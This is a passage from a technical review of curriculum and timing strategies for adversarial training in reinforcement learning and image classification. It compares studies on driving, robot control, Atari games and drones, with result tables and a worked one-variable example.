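*Improving Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Schott, Hajri and Lamprier, 2021) applied the idea in a driving simulator, where an agent steers a car through four lanes of traffic and an adversary shifts the positions and speeds of nearby cars. The agent first trained for 1 million steps in light traffic with no adversary. The study then compared two ways of continuing the training. Both used fictitious self-play, in which the adversary mixes its latest attacks with an average of its earlier ones so that the agent doesn't prepare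 for only one attack.

- In the sequential version, the adversary trained alone for 1 million steps against the frozen agent. The agent then trained for 1 million steps against it.
- In the alternating version, the two took turns of 10,000 steps each, for the same total of 2 million.

The alternating agent began to improve at once. The sequential agent didn't train for the first million steps, so its performance stayed flat, but it finished ahead. Schott and colleagues attribute this to its having learned against a more effective adversary. The alternating agent was ahead two million steps into the run but behind by the end of the third million, so which order looks faster depends on when the comparison stops.

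This comparison is better controlled than most because each player got the same number of steps in both versions. But it doesn't test the effect of training without an adversary first, because both versions started from the same agent trained that way. The study measured how the agents drove in traffic twice as dense, but did not report their return under attack in the final tests.

A third method beat both. It needs no trained adversary, because it uses the agent's own value function V. For the agent's current observation x, it computes the change

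−ε ∇V(x) / ‖∇V(x)‖,

which is a step of length ε in the direction that lowers the estimated value fastest, and then moves the surrounding cars to match. Agents trained this way improved sharply as soon as the clean phase ended, and drove in dense traffic as well as agents trained in it. This kind of adversary has a reason of its own to wait for a clean phase, since the value function of an untrained agent gives no useful information about which traffic is dangerous. Part of its lead may come from a larger share of the training, though. Its agent learned for all 2 million steps after the clean phase, whereas the agents in self-play learned for only 1 million.

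Srinivasan, Paras and Bera (2025) later followed the sequential order on a simulated highway in *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a driver among rule-following cars, trained an adversarial car to make that driver crash, and then trained a driver against the finished adversary. The last driver earned more reward among adversarial cars than the first. Again, no driver faced the adversary from the start, so the result supports adversarial training in general but does not show when to introduce the adversary.

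### Fine-tuning robots that learned from recorded data

The fullest study of a clean start followed by an adversary is *Adversarial Fine-Tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (Ayabe, Kera and Kawamoto, 2025). Its clean phase is offline, so the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded steps without acting in the simulator. The recordings came from expert policies for three simulated robots: the one-legged Hopper, HalfCheetah and Ant. The agent trained on them for 5 million steps, with a penalty for choosing actions unlike the recorded ones. It then trained online for 1 million steps without the penalty, while an adversary disturbed its motors.

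The adversary multiplies each motor command by 1 + δ, where δ lies between −0.3 and 0.3 for Hopper and HalfCheetah and between −0.5 and 0.5 for Ant. With δ = −0.3 at the knee, the knee motor delivers 70% of the commanded torque. Before fine-tuning, Ayabe and colleagues found the values most damaging to the offline policy using differential evolution, a search that repeatedly recombines its best candidates. The adversary therefore did not adapt as the agent improved. During fine-tuning, it acted with probability 0.5 for Hopper and 0.1 for the other two robots. In the tests under attack, it always acted, using disturbances from a new search.

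The table gives the clean score followed by the score under attack. A random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100, and each entry averages five training runs.

| Training route | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline only | 111.1 / 13.7 | 96.6 / 12.1 | 119.9 / −21.0 |
| From scratch, with the adversary | 80.9 / 57.0 | 34.2 / 27.6 | 34.4 / 24.0 |
| Offline, then online with no disturbance | 88.5 / 16.7 | 92.7 / 41.0 | 127.7 / 32.9 |
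| Offline, then random disturbances | 102.5 / 57.4 | 93.7 / 51.7 | 134.2 / 56.2 |
| Offline, then the adversary | 84.3 / 83.5 | 89.7 / 55.3 | 130.0 / 91.6 |

Adversarial fine-tuning gave the best score under attack on every robot. The fine-tuned agents usually got worse when the adversary first appeared, then recovered quickly and overtook the agents trained from scratch.

This comparison is weaker support for a clean phase than it looks, because the from-scratch agents had no expert recordings. Without any disturbance, the HalfCheetah and Ant agents trained from scratch reached only about a third of an expert's score. They had barely learned to run, and their low scores under attack mostly reflect that. The from-scratch HalfCheetah agent kept 81% of its clean score under attack, against 62% for the fine-tuned one. On Ant both kept about 70%, and the fine-tuned agent kept much more only on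 Hopper.

Ayabe and colleagues also describe their method as sample-efficient, but they count only online steps, which leaves out the clean phase. Testing the effect of timing would require giving both agents the same recordings or giving neither agent any, and no row of the table reports such a comparison.

The table shows that a clean phase can't replace the adversary. Online training with no disturbance raised Hopper's score under attack by only 3 points, compared with 70 when the adversary was present. For HalfCheetah, however, two-thirds of the gain came from online training alone, perhaps because practice in the simulator corrected weaknesses that the recordings had left in the policy.

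The new robustness was also partly specific to the adversary. In a further test, the disturbances changed at every step instead of staying fixed for an episode. Ant's score in this test fell from 72.1 before fine-tuning to 49.6 after 3 million steps of fine-tuning against fixed disturbances. On Hopper and HalfCheetah, the same fine-tuning helped against the changing disturbances.

### Fixed, linear and adaptive probabilities

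A clean phase still leaves open how often the adversary should act once it has started. Ayabe and colleagues compared three rules for q. The first holds q fixed. The second raises it by a constant amount at each update. The third adjusts it to the agent's results:

change in q = η × (R̄ₙ − R̄ₙ₋₁),

where R̄ₙ is a running average of the agent's test scores and η sets the size of the response. The changes add up in a simple way. As long as q stays between 0 and 1, its current value is its starting value plus η times the agent's total improvement since then. If the score stops rising, so does q, and if the score falls, q falls with it.

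Ayabe and colleagues set the peak of the linear increase so that both changing schedules gave the same average exposure to the adversary. Both ran for 3 million steps. As before, the table gives the clean score, then the score under attack.

| Schedule | Online steps | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1M | 84.3 / 83.5 | 89.7 / 55.3 | 130.0 / 91.6 |
| Linear | 1M | 95.1 / 30.7 | 91.7 / 58.7 | 125.0 / 84.6 |
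| Adaptive | 1M | 100.2 / 87.9 | 89.0 / 63.4 | 124.8 / 98.2 |
| Linear | 3M | 76.5 / 79.1 | 88.7 / 76.4 | 123.7 / 117.7 |
| Adaptive | 3M | 97.5 / 81.5 | 93.0 / 75.1 | 130.8 / 118.5 |

After 1 million steps, the adaptive schedule had the best score under attack on all three robots. The linear schedule was far behind on Hopper, but it still had two-thirds of its run to go. By 3 million steps, the two were within 3 points of each other under attack on every robot, but the adaptive schedule led in clean scores by 21 points on Hopper, 4 on HalfCheetah and 7 on Ant.

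Ayabe and colleagues attribute the linear schedule's weaker clean scores to the replay buffer. As q rises, disturbed steps make up a growing share of the stored data. Most updates then teach the agent to cope with faulty motors and few reinforce normal walking, so the skill learned in the clean phase fades.

The effect can be large. Suppose q rises steadily from 0 to 0.9 over 3 million steps, and the buffer holds the latest million steps. The disturbed share of the stored data is 15% after the first million steps, 45% after the second million, and 75% at the end. The adaptive schedule avoids this when the agent's progress levels off, because q then stops rising.

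This account is plausible but wasn't tested directly, because none of the experiments held the mix of data in the buffer constant while q rose. The large gap on Hopper also depends on the checkpoint. At 2 million steps, the linear schedule had the better clean score, 86.8 against 75.0. Hopper's scores swung so much between checkpoints that the final gap may be partly luck.

The paper also derives a condition under which raising q is safe. Let ΔJ be the agent's expected improvement at the current q, and let L be the most that its return can fall per unit rise in q. Expected return then does not drop if q rises by no more than

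ΔJ / L.

An agent that has levelled off in its clean phase has a ΔJ of about zero, so this condition doesn't guarantee that any sudden onset is safe, however small. Such an onset may still be harmless in the long run, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. The lack of a guarantee is consistent with the temporary drop in the fine-tuned agents.

### Delayed training of image classifiers

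Researchers studied delayed adversaries earlier in image classification, where they could run more controlled comparisons. There, the adversary slightly changes an image's pixels to make the network misclassify it. Adversarial training finds such changes for every image and trains the network on the altered images. The standard method for finding the changes is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several small steps toward a higher error while keeping the change to each pixel within the budget.

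Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, found that strong attacks early in training were unnecessary and possibly harmful. When they trained a network on CIFAR-10 images for 120 epochs, replacing the ten-step attack with a much weaker one-step attack for the first 20 epochs made the final network significantly more robust. They suggest that a network trained on strong attacks from the start overfits to them. The early phase still used an adversary, so the result supports starting with a weak one but does not show that training can start without one.

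Gupta and colleagues tested a fully trained robust network on adversarial images generated from its own earlier versions. It performed almost as well on images from the early epochs as on unaltered ones, because the early attacks had targeted weaknesses that the final network didn't have. They therefore trained on ordinary images first, which cut training time by a factor of up to 2.5 with comparable or better accuracy on both ordinary and adversarial images.

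In the reported timings for one large network, 155 epochs took 14.7 hours with attacks and 2.2 hours without. Starting the attacks halfway through would cut the total to about 8.5 hours.

*Ignition Phase*, by Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), repeated the approach with several methods and datasets. With 20 clean epochs out of 100, a CIFAR-10 network rose from 70.2% to 73.0% on ordinary images, while its accuracy under a demanding set of attacks stayed at 36.2%. Robustness climbed steeply within a few epochs of the switch. They also varied the length of the clean phase:

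| Clean share of training | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67.5% | 40.1% |
| 10% | 68.4% | 40.4% |
| 20% | 68.4% | 40.2% |
| 30% | 68.1% | 40.1% |
| 40% | 67.1% | 39.1% |
| 50% | 64.0% | 36.8% |
| 60% | 62.1% | 35.1% |

A clean phase of up to 30% of training did no harm and reduced the computation needed. The small gains at 10% and 20% could easily be due to chance. Beyond 30%, accuracy fell on both adversarial and ordinary images, even though the network had seen more ordinary ones. But the total length of training was fixed, so a longer clean phase also meant less adversarial training.

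These findings transfer imperfectly to reinforcement learning. A classifier trains on the same photographs and correct labels however badly it performs, whereas an agent's data depend on its policy. For example, an agent that keeps falling over collects data mainly about falling. An early adversary could therefore harm an agent more than it harms a classifier, which strengthens the case for an initial phase without one.

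But a clean phase can also do more harm in reinforcement learning than in classification, because an agent's policy affects what data it collects, while a classifier is given its data. In the valley with two bridges, an agent trained only in clear air keeps taking the short, narrow bridge and gets little experience of the wide one. When the fog comes, it has to discover a route that it had good reason to ignore in clear air.

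### When the attack leaves the agent helpless

The case for a clean phase depends on the agent still earning some reward once the adversary is introduced. But an agent trained only without an adversary may do so badly under attack that it earns no reward, which leaves it in the same position as an untrained agent.

In *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, Wang and Liu (2025) found this problem in Overcooked, a game in which one agent controls two cooks who make and serve onion soup. Their adversary acts only before play begins, making up to three changes, such as putting an onion or a dish on an empty counter. It picks the changes most likely to alter the agent's choices. On a kitchen layout called Cross, these changes cut the average score from 399.5 to 5.0.

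Wang and Liu add a stage between the clean phase and the fine-tuning. They record the agent playing normally, edit the recordings to show the misplaced objects, and use supervised learning to train the agent to act in the edited scenes roughly as it did in the originals. The match is deliberately loose, because an agent that copied its old actions exactly would learn to ignore the objects. A second part of the training target keeps the agent's behaviour in the normal kitchen unchanged. This stage only has to get the cooks working again, and 8 million steps of reinforcement learning follow in a mixture of normal and altered kitchens.

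The following scores are averages over the paper's six kitchen layouts.

| Training | Normal kitchen | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Normal kitchen only, with extra training | 374 | 18 |
| Varied starting kitchens | 368 | 129 |
| Normal kitchen, supervised stage, then varied kitchens | 418 | 164 |

The agents in the middle row apparently trained with altered kitchens from the beginning, so the last two rows roughly compare an early start with a late one. The late start did better on average in both columns, but under attack the early start did better on two of the six layouts and tied on a third. The late-start agents also had 10 million steps of clean training before the 8 million of fine-tuning, and the paper doesn't give a total for the early-start agents.

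The early-start agents evidently learned despite the altered kitchens, even without a clean phase. They also trained in normal kitchens, and the adversary couldn't intervene once play began.

Wang and Liu did not try fine-tuning without the supervised stage, so they haven't shown that it was necessary. Other evidence suggests that such a stage is sometimes unnecessary. After its offline phase, Ayabe and colleagues' Ant agent scored −21 under attack, worse than a random policy, but it recovered without supervised training. The adversary acted with a probability of only 0.1 during fine-tuning, so the agent still earned reward between attacks. Behzadan and Munir's Atari agents also recovered when enough of their observations stayed unaltered. Leaving part of the experience undisturbed is simpler than adding supervised learning, but it may not be enough against an adversary that removes all reward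 whenever it acts.

### Habits that are hard to undo

The other objection is that an agent trained first without an adversary may struggle to adapt when one is introduced. Researchers have described two possible reasons for this in neural networks. Primacy bias is a tendency to overfit to early experience and make poor use of later experience. Loss of plasticity is a decline in a network's ability to learn anything new after long training.

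In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues let an agent collect 100 steps of experience, updated its networks 100,000 times on that data, and then trained it normally. The agent failed to learn its task even after hundreds of thousands of new steps. Periodically resetting part of the network, while keeping the replay buffer, reduced the primacy bias in ordinary training. In *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2024), Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues repeatedly changed the floor's friction under a simulated Ant, and standard PPO agents performed worse over time.

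Neither study used an adversary, so applying their results to an initial phase without one is an inference, although changing friction is the kind of disturbance that robust training tries to prepare for. Primacy bias also doesn't clearly show when to introduce the adversary, because an agent that overfits to early experience would overfit to early attacks as much as to early training without them. If the adversary is unskilled at first, those early attacks would also prepare the agent poorly for later ones.

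Some evidence comes from adversarial training. Gupta and colleagues found that switching to adversarial training late hurt accuracy when the switch came after a planned cut in the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the network. They concluded that the network could no longer adapt, and warned against training to full convergence before the adversary starts. The falling accuracy in the *Ignition Phase* table may have the same cause. Wang and colleagues lowered the learning rate gradually over the whole run, so it was still at about 90% of its initial value for a switch after 20 of the 100 epochs, but at about 35% for a switch after 60. If a low learning rate is the cause, the remedy is to raise it again when the adversary starts.

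The effects of clean training can also persist through the penalty and data carried into fine-tuning. When Ayabe and colleagues kept the penalty for departing from recorded actions during fine-tuning, their agents improved more slowly and ended slightly less robust. Adding offline data to the new replay buffer helped HalfCheetah and Ant, but a large amount slowed Hopper's adaptation. Without the penalty, and with little or no old data, all three robots adapted within a million steps, so the behavior they had learned earlier was not permanent.

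Less hopefully, Song found that a trained agent can keep failing scenarios that an untrained one learns. Theorists have also proved that a controller that is optimal without an adversary can be a bad starting point for robust training. In such a case, the problem comes from what the agent correctly learned in the clean phase, so raising the learning rate or emptying the replay buffer would not fix it.

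## Raising the adversary's strength in stages

Even after a clean phase, an agent can still be helpless against a strong adversary introduced at full strength. The argument for stages is that practice at each level of strength prepares the agent for the next, so it never meets an adversary far beyond its ability. This is a form of curriculum learning, in which a learner gets easy examples before hard ones.

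The falling temperature on Ant and the linear schedule in the offline-to-online study raise the difficulty continuously. The methods below raise it in steps, so the designer can test the agent before each increase.

### A one-variable example

The following example is an illustration and comes from no source. An agent has to keep a cart close to a mark on the floor. If x is the cart's distance from the mark, then at each step

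x' = x + u + w,

where x' is the next distance, u is the agent's correction and w is the adversary's push. The agent plays u = −kx, so the number k is all it has to learn. It pays x² + u² at every step. The adversary gains whatever the agent pays, but has to pay γ²w² for its push. Here γ is the price of pushing and has nothing to do with the discount factor. A low price makes a strong adversary.

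Suppose the adversary pushes equally hard at every step. The cart drifts until the agent's correction exactly cancels the push, which happens at x = w/k. From then on the agent pays w²/k² + w² per step and the adversary pays γ²w². For k between 0 and 1, no other pattern of pushes serves the adversary better, so the agent's worst-case cost is finite only if

γ > √(1 + 1/k²).

Below that penalty, the adversary gains at every step indefinitely. The table shows an agent trained in stages, each time to the best k for the penalty listed.

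| Latest training | k | Agent can face any γ above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.100 | 10.05 |
| No adversary | 0.618 | 1.90 |
| γ = 3 | 0.673 | 1.79 |
| γ = 1.8 | 0.802 | 1.60 |
| γ = 1.6 | 0.875 | 1.52 |

After training without an adversary, the agent can train against one at γ = 3 but not at γ = 1.8. At γ = 1.8, a steady push of 1 adds about 3.62 per step to the agent's cost, while the adversary's penalty is only 3.24, so the worst-case cost is infinite. It stays infinite if k changes slightly, so the agent gets no signal about whether a small change is an improvement. Training at γ = 3 raises k to 0.673, which is just enough to make the worst-case cost finite at γ = 1.8.

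The agent has to finish most of each stage before it moves on. To face γ = 1.8, it needs a k above 0.668, which is about nine-tenths of the way from 0.618 to 0.673. The steps also have to shrink as γ approaches √2 (about 1.41), because no agent of this kind can withstand a γ at or below that value. One step can lower γ by 1.2, from 3 to 1.8, but the next can lower it by only about 0.2. Lowering γ in equal steps would be too slow at first or too fast later.

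The untrained agent in this example could skip the clean phase and start against a very weak adversary with γ = 11. Training would take it to k = 0.622, almost the same as with no adversary. Solving the equations for γ = 1.8 directly gives the same final policy as training in stages, k = 0.802. The stages matter only to a learner that improves its current policy a little at a time, as reinforcement learning usually does.

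Infinite cost also makes the barrier sharper than in most simulators, where episodes end and the adversary's strength is capped. A simulated walker facing too strong an adversary gets a low return, but it may still get enough reward to learn from.

### Stability in linear-quadratic games

The cart is a very small linear-quadratic game, in which the next state depends linearly on the current state and both players' actions, and the costs are squares. Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020) studied Pinto and colleagues' method in such games in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, and observed that greedily alternating the two players' updates can easily destabilise the system. In the cart example, this would happen if the adversary took its turn at γ = 1.8 against an agent with k = 0.618. A harder push would always earn the adversary more, so it would have no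 best push and would push harder the longer it trained.

Zhang and colleagues proposed other algorithms, including one that nests one player's updates inside the other's. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2020), which published the paper, said its main contribution was that the controller stays robustly stabilising while it learns. In the cart example, k would have to stay high enough at every update to keep the worst-case cost finite.

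A method that never leaves the set of safe controllers has to start inside it. The best controller without an adversary may lie outside that set, as k = 0.618 does at γ = 1.8, so a policy that performs well without an adversary can be a bad starting point. Training in stages is one way to reach the set, because each stage can end with a controller that is safe for the next. This point about stages is an inference from the stability result.

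The same reviewer objected that few systems in practice have linear dynamics everywhere, so the guarantee doesn't carry over to a simulated walker. The underlying problem probably still applies there. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint* (2022) warns that in systems that are hard to stabilise, an adversary that is too strong can bias the agent's data, make learning unstable and even reduce robustness.

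### Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum Learning

In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum*, Wu and Vorobeychik (2022) tested staged training on four Atari games. Their agents were deep Q-networks (DQNs), which estimate each action's Q-value from the screen image and choose the action with the highest value. The adversary could change each pixel's brightness by at most ε. Brightness runs from 0 to 255, so an ε of 25/255 allows a change of about a tenth of the range.

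Earlier work on image classifiers had raised the budget in small steps, and some of it adjusted the strength separately for each picture according to whether the attack succeeded. Wu and Vorobeychik point out that an agent offers no equivalent measure for a single screen image, because its success is the total reward of an episode. Their method, BCL, therefore tests whole policies between stages:

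1. Make a list of rising budgets, usually 1/255 apart, and start with an agent that can already withstand a small one.
2. Make several copies of the best agent so far and train each against the next budget for 4.5 million frames. Within each run, the budget rises gradually from the previous level to the new one.
3. Score each copy by its clean return plus its average return under attack at the new and previous budgets.
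4. Keep the copy with the best score and discard the others.
5. Test that copy against higher budgets. The cautious version always moves up one level, while the skipping version goes straight to the lowest budget that still defeats the agent.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the agent reaches the target budget.

The skipping version can also stop making copies as soon as one copy passes a set score. Wu and Vorobeychik found it crucial to include the clean return in this score, because agents with a high clean return tended to be more stable in later stages.

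More stages make each step easier but add chances to fail, and the extra copies reduce that risk. Suppose, for illustration, that a training run succeeds with probability 0.9 and one failed stage ruins everything after it. With one run per stage, a series of 22 stages succeeds only about 10% of the time (0.9^22). With three independent copies per stage, all three fail with probability 0.001, so the whole series succeeds about 98% of the time.

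The adversary takes one gradient step from a random starting point to find a false image that makes the agent choose a bad action. A separate copy of the Q-network estimates how bad the action is. A simpler attack only steers the agent away from its best action, and may leave it with one that is almost as good. Wu and Vorobeychik store each false image's perturbation in the replay buffer to save computation. They also cut the buffer from 200,000 steps to 50,000 so that training uses recent attacks. A small buffer might also reduce the build-up of outdated data that Ayabe and colleagues suspected in their linear schedule.

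### Results on Pong

A game of Pong ends with a score between −21 and 21. The following table gives the median of three independent series. Every method scored at least 20.8 with no adversary.

| Training | Starting agent | 10/255 | 20/255 | 25/255 | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run at a fixed budget | plain DQN | 9.9 | −20.8 | −21.0 | 1 |
| Every stage, one copy | plain DQN | 20.4 | −21.0 | −21.0 | 25 |
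| BCL, every stage, three copies | RADIAL-DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 66 |
| BCL with skipping, up to three copies | RADIAL-DQN | 21.0 | 20.9 | 20.9 | about 19 |

RADIAL-DQN is an existing robust agent trained with calculated limits on how much a disturbance could change its Q-values. Both BCL versions played almost perfectly at a disturbance strength of 25/255, where the other two methods lost nearly every point.

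Wu and Vorobeychik give 5/255 as the largest perturbation that any earlier method could tolerate on Pong. That figure came from a version of RADIAL built on a learning algorithm other than DQN. BCL started from the DQN version, which scored −17.7 at 5/255.

Each score under attack is the lowest from four attacks, averaged over 20 episodes. All four use the network's gradients to compute a false image. The evaluation did not include a learned adversary that plans over an episode, the kind that did the most damage to Robust-SAC in Nakanishi and colleagues' tests, so the near-perfect scores may overstate the agents' robustness.

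Testing with several attacks exposed one serious weakness. At a perturbation size of 15/255, a RoadRunner agent that Wu and Vorobeychik trained in stages with the RADIAL method scored 41,045 against a 30-step gradient attack, but only 6,350 against an attack that tried 1,000 random starting points. They attribute such gaps to obfuscated gradients, which give an attack little useful direction even though damaging images exist.

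### Did the stages make the difference?

The two methods that started from a plain DQN give the fairest comparison between a jump and a gradual rise. Both train one copy at a time, but one goes straight to a fixed budget while the other raises the budget through every level. This table gives their results and BCL's on the other three games.

| Game and budget | One run at a fixed budget | Every stage, one copy | BCL, every stage | BCL with skipping |
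|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, 10/255 | 0.0 | 22.0 | 28.8 | 20.0 |
| Freeway, 20/255 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 17.4 | 20.8 |
| BankHeist, 5/255 | 129 | 245 | 1,143.5 | 1,095.5 |
| BankHeist, 15/255 | 0 | 0 | 250.5 | 586.5 |
| RoadRunner, 5/255 | 20,160 | 37,745 | 31,305 | 40,060 |
| RoadRunner, 15/255 | 0 | 0 | 6,335 | 1,195 |

The gradual rise beat the jump on all four games at the lowest budget tested, but both failed completely at the highest. Part of the advantage may come from extra training, since Wu and Vorobeychik gave every method the same number of frames per run, but the staged agents had 15 to 25 runs and the others had one.

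However, total training can't explain BCL's whole lead on Pong. The skipping version used fewer runs than the simple staged method (19 against 25) and still did far better at high budgets. Its RADIAL starting agent may have helped, because the simple method started from an agent with no robustness. The main comparison changes both the starting agent and the number of copies, so it can't separate their effects.

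Wu and Vorobeychik also tested the effect of retraining separately by running two versions of staged RADIAL training, both starting from RADIAL-DQN. One trained a single copy per stage, while the other retrained up to three times when the clean return fell below a set level. At a perturbation size of 10/255, the retries raised the median return from 9.7 to 33.4 on Freeway and from 59.5 to 1,223.5 on BankHeist. On Pong the median rose from −20.6 to 21.0, but this large change reflects only one additional success, since two of three training series succeeded with retries and one of three without.

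These results are stronger evidence for checking the agent between stages than for using stages at all. Simply raising the adversary's strength without checks helped only at low budgets, and a bad run at one level became the starting point for the next.

The evidence from PPO agents on two other games is mixed. On FruitBot, three agents trained directly at 20/255 scored between 21.0 and 26.0 under attack, and three that reached that budget in stages scored between 24.2 and 26.2, so the ranges overlap. On Jumper, agents trained directly at 40/255 scored between 3.5 and 4.0, while staged agents that started from ordinary PPO scored between 6.0 and 7.8. The staged Jumper agents needed only four stages, and one copy per stage was enough because PPO training was more stable. But they again trained for longer than the direct agents, with four runs of 25 million steps instead of one.

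### What BCL costs

On Pong, one DQN run at a fixed budget took about 12 hours on a single graphics card and used 4.5 million frames. The cautious version needed 66 runs, or roughly 790 hours and 297 million frames. Skipping reduced this to about 230 hours and 87 million frames. None of these totals includes training the starting agent.

Skipping cut the total number of runs across the four games from 213 to about 105, with savings ranging from 30% on BankHeist to 71% on Pong. Wu and Vorobeychik were surprised that the skipping version was also typically more robust, although it did much worse on RoadRunner at 15/255. They suggest that skipping may stop the agent from overfitting to weak attacks, in which case some intermediate stages can make the agent less robust as well as waste time.

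### Small and large steps

*Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments*, the drone study mentioned earlier, reports a different result about step size. Raising the adversary's budget in steps of 0.25 worked better than steps of 1.0 or 2.0. Panda, Perrusquía and Guo first posted the paper in June 2025. Their simulated drone had to reach a destination among moving obstacles. Training in stages began with a policy already robust to an adversary that interfered with the drone's actions. A new adversary then falsified the drone's observations, and its budget rose from 2.0 to 5.0 in steps of 0.25.

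At each stage, the method tries to keep the drone's value estimates from changing too abruptly. It measures the TD error, the gap between a value estimate and the target used to update it, over many samples, and trains the value network to keep the distribution of these errors close to that of the previous stage. The adapted network then serves as the reference for the next stage.

The step-size test used a constant error of 0.05 units in the drone's reported position, with eight moving obstacles and 100 episodes. Larger increments led to excessive caution, which Panda and colleagues attribute to the value network having to match errors from two very different conditions.

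The study's explanation fits its method well, because the value network learns each stage by imitating the previous one. The result may therefore not hold for methods that don't use the previous stage as a reference. The study's theoretical guarantee doesn't settle the question either, because one of its limits on the loss of reward adds up the shifts in TD error over all stages. Dividing a large shift into many small ones doesn't necessarily lower that total.

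The comparison may also confound step size with the amount of training, because the algorithm runs for a fixed number of episodes at each stage. Going from 2.0 to 5.0 takes 13 stages in increments of 0.25, four in increments of 1.0, and two in increments of 2.0. If the researchers used the same number of episodes per stage for every step size, the policy with the smallest steps trained more than three times as long as either of the others. The 100 test episodes show how each trained policy varies from flight to flight, but not whether another training run would give the same ranking. Panda and colleagues leave tests with independently trained seeds to future work.

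The starting point also does not fit the explanation well. The starting policy had trained against disturbed actions, so it first encountered false observations at a budget of 2.0. That step was as large as the largest increment in the comparison, yet training still worked. A jump may be safer when the agent is already robust to something similar, or when the budget is low enough to do little damage.

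The drone result and BCL's skipping are easier to reconcile if the size of a step depends on what the agent can already do. BCL skips a budget only after a test shows that the agent can withstand it, so the next level may be several units away in ε, but it is the first that the agent fails. The drone study's larger increments were fixed in advance, without such a test. In the cart example, too, the drop in price from 3 to 1.8 is safe only because the agent's k has already passed 0.668.

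### Stages need tuning

A reasonable objection to staged training is that it replaces one choice, when to introduce the adversary, with many. Wu and Vorobeychik had to choose the first budget, the spacing, the number of copies and the score that counts as robust. To pass a stage on Pong, an agent in the skipping version had to score 20 both with and without the attack. On RoadRunner it had to score 40,000 without the attack and 12,000 with it. To set such thresholds, a designer has to know roughly what return is possible under attack, and part of the purpose of training is to find that out.

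A fixed threshold for skipping stages also becomes harder to meet as the budget rises, because the achievable return falls. Wu and Vorobeychik note that their agents rarely skipped stages at high budgets for this reason, and they suggest adjusting the threshold during training. Some settings outside the schedule also needed tuning. When they combined RADIAL with adversarial training on RoadRunner, they had to cut the learning rate to a thousandth of its usual value to protect the clean return.

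A larger ε doesn't necessarily make the adversary stronger, either. On FruitBot, the one-step attack used in training sometimes stopped doing damage, while a 30-step attack at the same ε still worked. Wu and Vorobeychik ended training at that point because continuing would have reduced robustness. Judged by ε alone, the stage would have looked harder, even though the training attack hardly affected the agent.

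In the drone study, Panda and colleagues had to choose an end point by hand as well as a step size. They saved policies at budgets of 3.0, 4.0 and 5.0 and kept the one from 4.0, which had the lowest median number of conflicts with obstacles and the least variation. They made this choice using the same false-position error and number of obstacles as in the step-size test, so the attack was new to the policy but not to the selection process. Training through all the stages took 2.35 hours on one graphics card, far less than BCL, but that excludes training the robust starting policy and any time spent trying other schedules.

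## Letting the agent's progress set the adversary's strength

A schedule set in advance assumes that the designer knows how fast the agent will learn. Suppose a robot learns to walk after 300,000 steps in one run, but takes 700,000 in another run of the same algorithm with a different seed. An adversary that starts at step 500,000 is late for the first run and early for the second. Learning speed can vary even more between tasks than between seeds, so a schedule that suits a simple cart may not suit a four-legged robot.

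An adaptive schedule adjusts the adversary's strength based on the agent's performance rather than elapsed training time. The training program tests the agent regularly, strengthens the adversary if the result is good enough, and otherwise leaves the adversary unchanged or weakens it. Ayabe and colleagues' adaptive probability works this way, and in fine-tuning it outperformed a probability that rose linearly. Other researchers have applied the idea to agents that learn from scratch.

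### How Quantal Adversarial RL works

Quantal Adversarial RL (QARL), the method in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula*, leaves the adversary's maximum force alone and changes how well the adversary plays. It adds two terms to the usual objective:

max over π, min over ν, of J(π, ν) + βH(π) − αH(ν).

H is entropy, a measure of how random a policy's choices are, and α and β are temperatures. The agent maximises the expression, so β sets how much it gains by acting randomly. The adversary minimises it, so the term −αH(ν) gives the adversary a reason to act randomly too.

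At the solution, the adversary chooses a force b in state s with probability proportional to

exp(−Q(s, b)/α),

where Q(s, b) is the agent's expected return after that force. Nakanishi and colleagues' formula for false observations has the same form, so a high α again makes the adversary's choices nearly random. As α approaches zero, the adversary almost always picks the most harmful force. Game theorists call this solution a quantal response equilibrium, and it becomes the ordinary equilibrium when both players are fully rational.

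In the experiments, the average temperature starts at 0.05 and can fall to 0.001. If one push lowers the agent's score by 0.05 points more than another, the adversary is only 2.7 times as likely to choose it at the starting temperature (e^1), but chooses it practically every time at 0.001 (e^50). If the difference is a whole point, the adversary is about 485 million times as likely to choose the more damaging push even at the start (e^20). The starting adversary is therefore close to random only among pushes with similar effects, and once it learns which push topples the robot, it will use that push even at the starting temperature.

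Each iteration of training runs as follows:

1. The program draws several temperatures from a probability distribution.
2. The adversary plays and learns at each temperature while the agent's policy stays fixed.
3. The agent plays and learns against the adversary at the same temperatures.
4. Test episodes give an estimate of the agent's return under attack.
5. The program shifts the distribution toward lower temperatures, as far as two limits allow.

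In step 5, the program looks for the distribution p that minimises

KL(p, target), subject to E[J] ≥ ξ and KL(p, previous p) ≤ 0.5.

One limit requires the agent's expected return under attack to stay at or above a threshold ξ. The other prevents sudden changes by limiting the KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. If the return falls below ξ, the temperature stays the same or rises again, and a higher temperature weakens the adversary.

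The threshold is low. For Hopper Hop, in which a one-legged robot has to hop forward, it is a return of 5, while the trained agents average about 50. Reddi and colleagues regard any return below 5 on this task as a catastrophic failure. For Ball in Cup, the threshold is 10, while most trained agents score about 480. An agent should clear these thresholds early, and after that only the second limit slows the fall in temperature. The published settings imply that the temperature can then reach its target in about 13 updates. So on easy tasks, the agent's progress may determine when QARL starts strengthening the adversary, but the strengthening may then follow a nearly fixed schedule.

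### QARL's results

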